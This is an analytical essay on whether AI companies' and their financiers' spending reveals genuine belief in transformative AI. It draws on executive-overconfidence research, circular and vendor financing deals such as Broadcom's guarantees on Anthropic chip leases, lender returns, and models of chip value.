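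The sample covered 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. In one test, chief executives counted as overconfident if they had at least twice kept options into the fifth year when the shares were more than 67% above the price at which the options let them buy. Of the 113 executives who had that opportunity, 58 did so. A stricter test counted only executives who had kept an option until its final year, usually the tenth. Of 661 executives, 85 met that definition.

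On average, the executives who waited didn't gain from any inside knowledge they had, since they beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, only 46% of the time.

For every additional dollar of cash flow, overconfident chief executives increased investment by about 23 cents more than other chief executives did, under the first test and with controls for company size and other factors. Malmendier and Tate explain that an overconfident executive wants to invest too much, but also thinks investors undervalue the company and so dislikes selling new shares. Extra cash lets the executive invest more without selling them. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was strongest at companies that depended most on selling shares.

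Even mild overconfidence can greatly increase spending. Suppose an investment of *I* returns 20√*I*. The best choice is to invest 100, which returns 200 for a profit of 100. In Malmendier and Tate's model, an executive who overestimates returns by 20% acts as if the investment returned 24√*I* and invests 144, which is 44% too much. The real return is 240, so the profit is 96, only 4% lower. An outsider who assumed the executive's estimates were accurate would infer the opportunity was 20% better than it is.

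Paying overconfident executives in shares doesn't solve the problem, because they already believe they are acting in shareholders' interests. Malmendier and Tate recommend a more active board, or limits on how executives can use the company's cash. Founder control makes both harder to impose.

Malmendier and Tate's test would be hard to apply to today's AI leaders. Founders may keep their shares to stay in control rather than because they expect the price to rise. Malmendier and Tate also found that overconfident executives preferred debt to new shares. AI companies have borrowed heavily, but companies also borrow because interest payments reduce their taxes.

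### Forecasts that are too narrow

Executives can be overconfident without being optimistic. For example, an executive may be right to expect demand of 10 gigawatts on average, but too sure that it will be close to 10. This is called overprecision.

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, measured overprecision in over 13,300 forecasts made between 2001 and 2011 by US finance executives, mostly chief financial officers. Each executive predicted the S&P 500's return over the next year and gave a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time. Only 36% of the ranges contained it, and even in the calmest quarters only 59% did. The ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, but a range covering the middle 80% of past returns would have been 42.2 points wide.

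Executives who were overprecise about the stock market were also overprecise about their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt, and investment rose in the years after such an executive joined. Ben-David and colleagues caution that they can't show that overprecision caused the increase, since an ambitious company might choose a bold finance chief. A follow-up, *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, found that finance chiefs widen their forecast ranges after a miss but still leave them too narrow.

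Overprecision matters most for companies that are trying to be careful. In the earlier example, company B thought demand could be anywhere from 0 to 20 gigawatts and built only 2 because overbuilding could ruin it. Suppose B becomes too confident and narrows its range to between 6 and 14. Its average forecast is still 10, but its 10th percentile rises from 2 to 6.8, so it builds more than three times as much. It thinks it has a 10% chance of overbuilding, but the real chance is 34%. Likewise, Anthropic's policy of planning for the 10th percentile is riskier than intended if its estimate of that percentile is too high.

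### A sincere belief that may be wrong

Spending reveals little about an executive's beliefs if their incentives are misaligned, so that they profit from a project whatever its prospects. Spending by an overconfident executive may reveal a sincere belief, but that belief is weaker evidence about AI.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, then learns that an executive expects it soon. A careful executive might have an 80% chance of expecting AGI soon if it were near and a 20% chance if it weren't. In that case, the observer's estimate would rise to 63%. An overconfident executive might have a 95% chance of expecting it soon if it were near and a 70% chance if it weren't. The observer's estimate would then rise to only 37%, even though the executive was just as sincere.

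The record since early 2025 gives some reason to trust AI leaders more than the older studies suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, but only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

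Some of the forecasting errors were large. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

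Some forecasters were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%. The median was also close on three other tests and clearly too low only on a cybersecurity test. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

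Todd's results are evidence against the claim that AI leaders are wildly overconfident about progress. They are weaker evidence about the leaders' judgement, because someone who always predicts rapid progress would also have looked accurate over 18 months of fast progress. The results also don't show whether data centers will make money. Revenue has beaten forecasts, but investors need profits that exceed the cost of the compute.

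It is also unclear how Todd's correction applies to longer forecasts. Amodei has a 50/50 hunch that a "country of geniuses" will arrive within one to three years. That range becomes one to four years if company leaders' forecasts are up to a year too early, but one to nine years if things take up to three times as long as they predict. Amodei says even a one-year delay could bankrupt a lab that had bought too much compute.

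## Who bears the loss if the investment fails?

Spending is good evidence of belief only if the spender stands to lose the money. An executive who shares the gains but not the losses may approve investments they expect to fail. A company can be in a similar position if suppliers, lenders or taxpayers would cover much of its loss.

Suppose a project costs *C* and will be worth *V* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A company bears a share *a* of the cost and keeps a share *b* of the gain. If *p* is its probability of success, it expects to gain *p* × *bV* and to pay *aC*, so it invests when

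*p* > *aC*/(*bV*).

The earlier project costs 100 and pays 400 if it succeeds, so a company that funds it alone needs a 25% chance of success to break even. If the company bears only a fifth of the cost and keeps half of the payoff, it spends 20 for a possible 200 and needs only a 10% chance.

A partner has to pay the other 80. If it gets the other half of the gain, it needs to believe that the probability of success is above 80/200, or 40%. Splitting the project this way lowers the probability the company needs to believe in and raises the one its partner needs. A partner who accepts such terms must be much more optimistic than the company, be earning something else from the deal, or have misjudged it.

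### Amazon's investment and Anthropic's purchases

In circular financing, as BIS describes it, chip makers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI labs or smaller cloud companies, which commit to buying chips or computing power from them for years. Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic works like this:

1. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over about ten years.
2. Amazon provides up to $15 billion as Anthropic's compute capacity grows.
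3. Amazon receives shares in Anthropic in return.
4. Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon records the payments as cloud sales.

Amazon profits from both the sales and the shares if Anthropic does well, but if Anthropic fails, Amazon loses its investment and has to find other customers for the data centers. The $15 billion would cover less than 14% of the minimum payments, or about 16 months' worth. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors, so Amazon isn't simply buying its own products.

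A supplier with high profit margins risks less than it appears to when it invests in a customer. Suppose a chip maker with a 70% gross margin invests 100 in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that it wouldn't otherwise have bought. The chip maker gets its 100 back as sales but spends 30 making the chips, so it has risked 30 for shares that cost 100. If the shares would be worth 400 when the lab succeeds, the investment makes sense at any probability of success above 7.5%.

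A 70% margin is realistic. Broadcom, which makes custom AI chips, had a gross margin of 68% on $19.3 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on February 1, 2026, though both figures include its software business.

The result depends on how many of the orders are new.

| Orders the lab wouldn't have placed otherwise | Extra profit on chips | What the chip maker risks | Invests if the lab's chance of success is above |
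|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 7.5% |
| 50 | 35 | 65 | 16.3% |
| None | None | 100 | 25% |

A chip maker that can already sell everything it makes is in the bottom row, because each chip it sells to the lab is one it can't sell to someone else. Investing in a customer is therefore better evidence of a supplier's confidence during a chip shortage than during a glut.

Myers West's June 2026 testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, lists a larger example, a partnership to deploy 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, linked to a $100 billion Nvidia investment in OpenAI. At the earlier estimate of $27 billion per gigawatt, the computing equipment would cost about $270 billion. If all of that went to Nvidia at a 70% margin, Nvidia would make $189 billion, more than enough to cover the loss if its OpenAI shares became worthless. But OpenAI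 would have to find the remaining $170 billion elsewhere.

### The case for vendor finance

Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, as carmakers do to drivers and aircraft makers sometimes do to airlines. A supplier often knows its customers better than a bank does, and can resell the product more easily if a customer defaults. Such lending becomes dangerous when the customers have no other source of money. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent learned this around 2000, when many of the young phone companies they had financed went bankrupt.

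Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from outside the circle, from businesses that use its models. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier. Investors couldn't have produced that growth by passing money between themselves. This is good evidence that demand is real, but it doesn't show that demand will be large enough to pay for everything the labs have ordered.

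Nvidia had been using its own balance sheet to support purchases by OpenAI and other customers, according to Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026). But in August 2026, it announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from other investors (NVIDIA, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reports that this would let customers finance chips and data centers while limiting Nvidia's risk. The companies had signed only memorandums of understanding, so the $500 billion was not yet a firm commitment.

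Nvidia would still bear some of the risk. According to Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026), Nvidia "may provide a residual-value support mechanism for up to 25%". Residual value is what equipment is worth when a lease or loan ends, whether early or on schedule. With this support, the supplier pays lenders part of any shortfall in that value. Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business* describes this as, in a sense, a price cut, because it lowers customers' borrowing costs but puts Nvidia's profits at risk.

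A chip maker could guarantee part of its chips' value simply to win a sale, without any confidence in what AI will be worth in five years. For example, if it sells chips for 100, spends 30 on making them and guarantees 25 of their value, it still keeps 45 if it has to pay the whole guarantee.

### Google's chips for Anthropic

Broadcom has taken on much larger guarantees. In May 2026, Apollo and Blackstone were marketing a debt deal of roughly $36 billion to buy Google's AI chips (TPUs) and lease them to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the final amount as $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems.

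The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle, a company created for a single transaction. It buys the chips in about 16 stages, as they become ready to install, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips.

Much of the money is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and similar lenders negotiate directly with borrowers. *标杆“芯片融资”交易* ("A Benchmark 'Chip Financing' Deal"), by 董 on a Chinese financial news site, describes who bought each part of the financing. Atlas SP, an Apollo business, also put in $0.8 billion of equity and owns the vehicle.

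| Part of the financing | Amount | Annual return | Buyers | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Banks | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Private investors | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | Atlas SP | No |

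Lenders who hold A1 and A2 notes collect first from any sale, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The next table shows who would lose if Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and paid nothing more. This scenario is harsher than any likely one, because the vehicle borrows gradually and Anthropic's rent reduces the debt.

| The chips sell for | Atlas SP loses | B noteholders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 noteholders lose |
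|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Nothing | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

Broadcom's profit on the equipment would offset part of what it paid under the guarantee. If it sold the vehicle all of its equipment for $35.3 billion at a 68% margin, it would make about $24 billion. It would then lose only about $5 billion overall if it had to pay the full $29 billion guarantee, or about $11 billion if its margin were 50%. Broadcom therefore has much less at risk on Anthropic than the amount it guaranteed, unless it could have sold the same equipment to a safer customer.

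Anthropic paid little upfront, but it owes the rent. If the rent repays all the debt over five years at about 6% interest, Anthropic will owe roughly $8 billion a year. That is nearly all of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but only about a sixth of its annualized revenue by May 2026. Signing the deal therefore required much less optimism by the time it closed in June than it would have at the end of 2025.

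### What the lenders had to believe

Unlike a shareholder, a lender can't accept long odds, because it earns the same interest whether Anthropic merely survives or builds AGI.

Comparing the returns on the A2 and B notes shows how confident a lender has to be that Anthropic will pay. An investor who puts 100 into A2 notes, which are nearly safe as long as Broadcom can pay, has 105.75 after a year. The same money in B notes becomes 108.5 if Anthropic pays. If the B investor would lose everything in a default, the two notes have the same expected return when the chance of payment is 105.75/108.5, or 97.5% a year. Over five years, that is an 88% chance that Anthropic keeps paying. If the investor expected to recover half, the required five-year chance would fall to 77%. Investors usually want extra return for taking risk, so the buyers were probably more confident than this.

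This deal is strong evidence of belief in Anthropic's survival. Epoch AI goes further, concluding from the deal and a set of data-center loans that financing is unlikely to hold back AI labs soon. It says investors arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue soared. That description fits the data-center loans better than the $34.5 billion deal, which makes up more than two-thirds of the total.

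In October, banks and Blackstone arranged another $63 billion to buy Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report, puts the senior debt that Broadcom supports at about $43.5 billion. If Broadcom supports none of the rest, about 31% of the money has no guarantee, up from 15% in June. Investors seem to have become more willing to rely on Anthropic and its chips.

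### Data centers and hidden debt

Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of debt for five data-center projects that will house Anthropic's systems. Anthropic pays the cloud company Fluidstack, which rents the buildings. The buildings' owners use the rent to repay investors. Google protects those investors against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, the developer TeraWulf has committed to finishing the buildings, so it bears much of the risk of delay. Once each building's lease begins, Google can cover missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Investors still charge 7.75% interest on the $3.2 billion of debt, which suggests they don't think Google's support fully protects them.

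Meta's guarantee at Hyperion similarly protects lenders if Meta leaves early. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they are economically similar to debt but mostly don't appear on the company's balance sheet.

These structures make it harder to infer a company's beliefs from its capex. A hyperscaler that rents a building instead of buying it replaces a large initial payment with years of rent, so its capex can fall while its commitments grow. A large project that carries its name may also put mostly other people's money at risk.

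### From cash flow to debt

Large technology companies used to pay for most investment out of their profits. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that the five hyperscalers had historically carried much less debt than other US companies, but that AI investment was becoming too large to fund from cash flow alone. Stratechery reports that Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon borrowed $108 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in slightly more than the first half of 2026. In June, Google also announced plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares.

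Borrowing alone doesn't remove a hyperscaler's risk. Alphabet has to repay an ordinary bond out of its other profits even if its data centers stand empty. Debt moves the risk to lenders only when the borrower might go bankrupt, or when a separate legal entity owes the money and lenders can't claim the parent company's other assets.

Private credit is growing quickly too. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that outstanding loans to AI-related companies had risen from almost nothing to over $200 billion, and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The companies paid 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers, so lenders seemed to consider the two groups about equally risky.

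Aldasoro and colleagues argue that these ordinary interest rates conflict with AI companies' very high share prices, so either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate future profits. But both groups could be right. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of failing, an 85% chance of modest success and a 10% chance of enormous profits. The chance of enormous profits could make its shares very valuable, while its lenders care only about the 5% chance of failure. The data also cover a broad group of AI, big-data and cloud businesses with an average loan of $169 million, so they are weak evidence about lending to the leading labs.

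### How one failure could spread

If Anthropic went bankrupt, Google would lose Anthropic's promised cloud payments, the value of its Anthropic shares, and whatever it had to pay towards Fluidstack's rent. SpaceX would lose its biggest customer. Broadcom would lose future orders and have to honour its guarantees.

Broadcom's exposure is growing. In June it guaranteed up to $29 billion, and supporting all of October's senior debt would add up to $43.5 billion. The total of up to $72.5 billion would equal about 20 months of operating income, based on the $10.8 billion that Broadcom (2026) reported for the three months to early May. According to KSL, the credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short period.

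Broadcom (2026) presented the June deal as the first on a platform for more than 20 gigawatts, so many more may follow. At up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require as much as $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same proportion as in June, it would be guaranteeing around $600 billion, and lenders could no longer treat its guarantee as nearly safe.

The resale value of the chips is the other weak point. If Anthropic fails because a rival has better models, the rival may want its chips. If it fails because demand for AI has collapsed, several companies may have to sell their chips at the same time, and the guarantees will cost the guarantors most when they are already losing sales. Rungcharoenkitkul's model includes these fire sales. Because AI hardware has few other uses, losses in a bust grow with the amount of debt, and one company's failure can spread to others,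 especially if a few companies account for most of the financial links.

Nvidia argues that its chips are safer collateral because many customers can use them. Axios agrees that older Nvidia chips have kept some value, but warns that a much more efficient design could lower the value of existing ones.

Outsiders can't easily tell how widely losses would spread. BIS warns that companies disclose the terms of these deals poorly and that borrowers may pledge the same asset to more than one lender. Most private credit funds still had modest exposure in early 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI-related loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending, so a bust would not necessarily ruin the funds.

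### Limited liability and hopes of rescue

Shareholders can't lose more than the company has, which can make a reckless project attractive to them. Suppose a company invests 20 of its own money and 80 of borrowed money in a project that may be worth 400. If the project fails, the company loses 20 and the lenders lose 80.

Lenders who understand this will demand a higher repayment. If they think the chance of success is 25%, they must be promised 320 to expect their 80 back on average. That leaves the company 80 if it succeeds, which is worth 20 on average, the same amount it put in. Limited liability lowers the chance of success the company must believe in to justify investing only if lenders underestimate the risk or expect someone else to cover their losses.

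| What the lenders expect | The company invests if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| They judge the risk correctly and expect no rescue | 25% |
| They judge it correctly and expect the government to repay half of the 80 if the project fails | 16.7% |
| They wrongly think the chance of success is 50% and expect no rescue | 8.3% |
| They expect the government to repay all 80 if the project fails | 6.3% |

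Myers West told the Senate that the public would absorb the downside of the AI boom and that a bailout was "arguably already underway". Some evidence suggests that companies have at least considered government support. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and chief executive Sam Altman said the company didn't want government guarantees for its data centers.

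Lenders don't appear to be counting on a government rescue. If they had been sure the government would repay them, they wouldn't have demanded 8.5% on the B notes when A2 notes paid 5.75%. A weaker expectation of rescue could still have lowered both rates, but we can't tell by how much from interest rates alone.

Losses can also reach the public without a rescue. Insurers such as Athene invest money that they owe to policyholders, and Stratechery warns that Nvidia's new platforms could draw on insurance and pension money in the same way. The people whose savings are at risk may have no opinion about AI. The decision to invest their money is evidence of what the asset managers believe, but even that evidence is uncertain when a manager has other reasons to make the deal. Apollo, for example, led the June financing and owns both the business that controls the vehicle and one of the insurers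 that bought the vehicle's notes.

Stratechery compares this with Jay Cooke, the banker who sold bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway in the 1870s. Cooke earned a 12% commission on every bond, plus railway stock, and sold to the public after institutions declined to buy. Those terms gave him reason to promote the bonds even if he doubted the railway. But he probably believed in it too, because he lent it deposits from his own bank, which failed in 1873.

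### Whose belief does each deal test?

The same chips can reveal different beliefs, depending on whose potential loss an observer examines.

| Commitment | Who could lose | What they had to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment in Anthropic | The supplier | Anthropic's shares or its extra orders will be worth the money |
| Anthropic's five-year chip lease | The lab's shareholders | Anthropic can earn enough from the chips to cover the rent |
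| Broadcom's guarantee | The supplier | Anthropic will probably pay, or the chips will keep enough value |
| A1 and A2 notes | The lenders, if Broadcom can't pay or the loss exceeds its limit | Broadcom will honour its guarantee |
| B notes | The lenders | Anthropic will very probably pay, or the chips will keep enough value |
| Nvidia's planned platforms | Mostly lenders, with final terms still unsettled | Customers will pay, or the chips will keep enough value |

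Hopes for AGI matter most to the lab's shareholders, including suppliers that own shares, because they would share in the profits. Among the lenders, the B noteholders' beliefs are the easiest to infer. They have no guarantee and won't earn more than 8.5% even if AGI arrives in 2028, so their investment shows confidence that Anthropic will still be able to pay its bills in 2031.

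## Should a company that expects transformative AI invest more or less?

Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, might multiply what a chip earns for its owner or make the chip nearly worthless, whereas the lenders who finance Anthropic's chips earn the same interest whether or not AGI arrives. Commentators who read a large budget as a sign of belief assume that a company expecting more from AI will buy more chips, but this follows only if the company also expects its chips to gain value when transformative AI arrives.

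### What the arrival of AI does to the value of a chip

Suppose a chip earns $1 a year. As in Wachter and Wachter's model, its owner requires a 15% return and the chip loses 25% of its value each year, so it has to earn 40% of its value annually. If AI never transforms the economy, the chip is worth $1/0.4, or $2.50.

Now suppose transformative AI has a chance *h* of arriving each year, and the chip will be worth *W* when it does. The chip's value today, *V*, has to satisfy

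0.4*V* = 1 + *h*(*W* − *V*).

The left side is what the owner needs each year. The right side is what the owner expects to get, which is earnings of 1 plus a chance *h* of gaining or losing the difference between *W* and *V*. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = (1 + *hW*)/(0.4 + *h*).

| Chip's value once AI arrives (*W*) | Value today if AI never arrives | If the chance is 10% a year | If the chance is 30% a year |
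|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Expecting AI makes the chip more valuable if *W* is above 2.5 and less valuable if *W* is below 2.5. The probability *h* affects only the size of the change. Under the diminishing returns assumed in Wachter and Wachter's model, a company that saw a 10% chance of AI arriving each year would want about twice as many chips as a sceptic if *W* were 10, but 28% fewer if *W* were 0.

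If conditions then stay steady, *W* depends on three things:

*W* = (yearly earnings after AI arrives × share the company keeps)/(required return + depreciation).

### Reasons to buy more

A chip that can do human work could earn far more than one that answers questions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the total pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. If AI running on 40 gigawatts of data centers did a tenth of their work at the same price, each gigawatt would bring in $125 billion a year, about ten times Amodei's estimate of what a gigawatt costs.

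Such earnings would attract competitors, and once manufacturers could make enough chips, an old chip would be worth no more than an equally useful new one. The owner's gain therefore depends on how long the shortage lasts. The table gives *W* if a chip earns 2, 5 or 10 a year during the shortage and 0.5 a year afterwards.

| Length of the shortage | Earns 2 a year | Earns 5 a year | Earns 10 a year |
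|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.9 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| One year | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Two years | 3.3 | 7.4 | 14.3 |

Data centers take one to two years to build, so a company that already had chips when transformative AI arrived could earn a lot before its rivals caught up. Even a six-month shortage would be long enough for this if earnings rose fivefold.

AI can also make compute more valuable by speeding up research. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check this.

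Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI quadruples the effective amount of research labour but compute stays the same, progress only roughly doubles, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. An extra chip also contributes about twice as much as before. If the price of chips and the value of progress don't change, a lab should keep buying chips until it has four times as much compute. METR put the share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI itself at 80%, but Tadepalli estimates that it is under half after allowing for such purchases.

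A company might also invest early because it expects a lead to last. If its AI improves its research before a rival's does, it can build the next AI sooner. But the leading labs have stayed close together so far. On Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026, above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from August (174.6) but below its Opus 5.5 from September (177.4). These scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, which cautions that Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable settings. The scores suggest a lead of two or three months at most among public models, which is too short to justify much spending unless AI research becomes far faster.

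### How much would a planner for the whole world invest?

The research organisation Epoch AI built a model called GATE to study how much AI investment could be worthwhile. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a cycle with three steps:

1. Investment buys more compute and pays for research into better chips and algorithms.
2. AI trained with more compute can do more kinds of work, and the remaining compute runs a large number of "digital workers".
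3. Digital workers, people and machinery produce output, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime. The planner can bring AI sooner by spending more, whereas the company in the chip example treats AI's arrival as fixed. Bringing full automation forward by one year could be worth up to $50 trillion, which is what the world's workers earn in a year. A company that expected to keep 2% of that would pay at most $1 trillion to bring automation forward by a year.

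The planner invests enormous sums. Epoch AI reported that investment in compute might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level in early 2025. Potlogea and Ho put the best total AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They also tested two reasons for spending less:

- **Benefits that go to others.** When the planner undervalued the benefits of research, because developers can't capture all of them, initial investment barely changed.
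- **Uncertainty.** When the planner also saw a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, initial investment fell to about 15% of world output.

Even 15% would be around $16 trillion, roughly 20 times what the five hyperscalers will spend in 2026.

These results are much better evidence about what would benefit the world than about what a company should do. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), applies the first adjustment only to research, so it doesn't show what a company would spend if it could keep only a small part of what its chips produced. The model also leaves out competing firms, prices and interest rates, and it assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough compute and innovation.

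Some of GATE's other predictions are hard to believe. With its default settings, it predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The model also includes adjustment costs, which limit how fast the planner can build. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub described some of the assumptions about these costs as controversial.

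Potlogea and Ho don't know why real investment is so much lower. They suggest that companies may expect to keep few of the benefits or may fear regulation and punitive taxes, and that investors may be too attached to what seems normal. Potlogea and Ho take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm AI could do. The gap isn't good evidence that companies doubt AI, because a company that accepted GATE's forecast of automation could still expect most of the gains to go to others.

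### Do better algorithms reduce the need for chips?

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes how the company's models have improved. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single training run.

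Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a company expecting rapid progress may not need fewer chips. Labs need compute for experiments, generating training data, and reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from their scores. Three Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and early 2025 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Judging a lab's need for compute by its largest training run would therefore miss much of the work that needs chips. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments suggest that it doesn't expect better algorithms to replace chips.

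Some algorithmic techniques also improve efficiency more in larger training runs, so a lab that discovers one has a new reason to buy chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that improves the efficiency of a small training run by a factor of 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by a factor of 4.

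Better algorithms can raise or lower the value of chips that serve customers, depending on how demand responds to price. Suppose a better algorithm lets every chip do twice as much work. If each 1% price cut raises demand by 2%, customers will buy the extra output once the price falls by 29%, and revenue per chip will rise by 41%. If each 1% cut raises demand by only 0.5%, the price has to fall by 75%, and revenue per chip will halve. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a May 2026 finding that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. As long as that continues, better algorithms are more likely to raise the value of existing chips than to lower it.

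### Reasons to wait

Better chips have a different effect, because they compete with the ones a company already owns. In 2022, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long a developer should wait before training a model that has to be ready by a certain date. Starting late allows the developer to buy better chips, but leaves less time to use them. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run that starts at time *S* and ends at time *T* gets a total amount of compute proportional to

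*e*^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*).

This is largest when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the developer should start 1/*g* years before the deadline, which means starting later when progress is faster.

| What improves while the developer waits | Growth rate (*g*) | Best length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and the developer's budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
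| Chips and algorithms, with more recent estimates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The last row uses later figures from Epoch AI, which estimated that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year and that computing power per dollar rises by a factor of 1.35. Training runs had been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and would reach the limit in about 2027 if that trend continued. Developers who rent chips have even more reason to wait, because they can rent many just before the deadline.

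By this logic, a company that needed its best model in 2029 might do most of its training in 2028 and spend little on it now. But the calculation assumes that chips earn nothing before the deadline, and many of today's chips serve paying customers. In the opening example, a company that waited a year to buy a chip worth 2.5 would save 40% of its value, or 1, but lose the 1 that the chip would have earned. If the company expected faster hardware progress to halve the chip's value within a year, waiting would save 65%, or about 1.6. That is more than the lost earnings, so the company should wait.

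A company that expects rapid progress may therefore buy fewer chips this year than a sceptical one. The chance to learn more before buying is another reason to wait.

### Who would collect the profits?

Even if transformative AI makes chips far more productive, their owners may not benefit, because competition could pass most of the gain to customers through lower prices. If a chip's output became ten times as valuable but its owner kept only 8% of that value, the owner would earn 0.8 a year from the chip, less than before AI arrived.

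Contracts can also pass the gain to someone else. A cloud company that has rented out its chips for five years at a fixed price will collect the same rent even if the chips become ten times as useful. For that company, *W* stays close to 2.5 until the lease ends, so its views on AGI should hardly affect how many chips it buys for that customer. The customer gets the benefit, so it has a strong reason to sign long leases if it expects AGI soon. A hyperscaler that expects AGI may therefore change its spending less than the lab that rents from it.

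Slow adoption delays revenue and so lowers *W*. A chip that earned 10 a year from the moment AI arrived would be worth 25. If it earned only 1 a year for the first three years and 10 a year after that, it would be worth about 9. Delay alone can't push *W* below 2.5 in this example, because the chip never earns less than it did before AI arrived. But delay can still ruin a company that borrowed against the higher value.

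Governments might take much of the profit through taxes, price limits or seizure. If a company expected its chips to be worth 10 before any such measures, the prospect of transformative AI would be a reason to buy fewer chips only if the company expected to lose more than three-quarters of that value to those measures.

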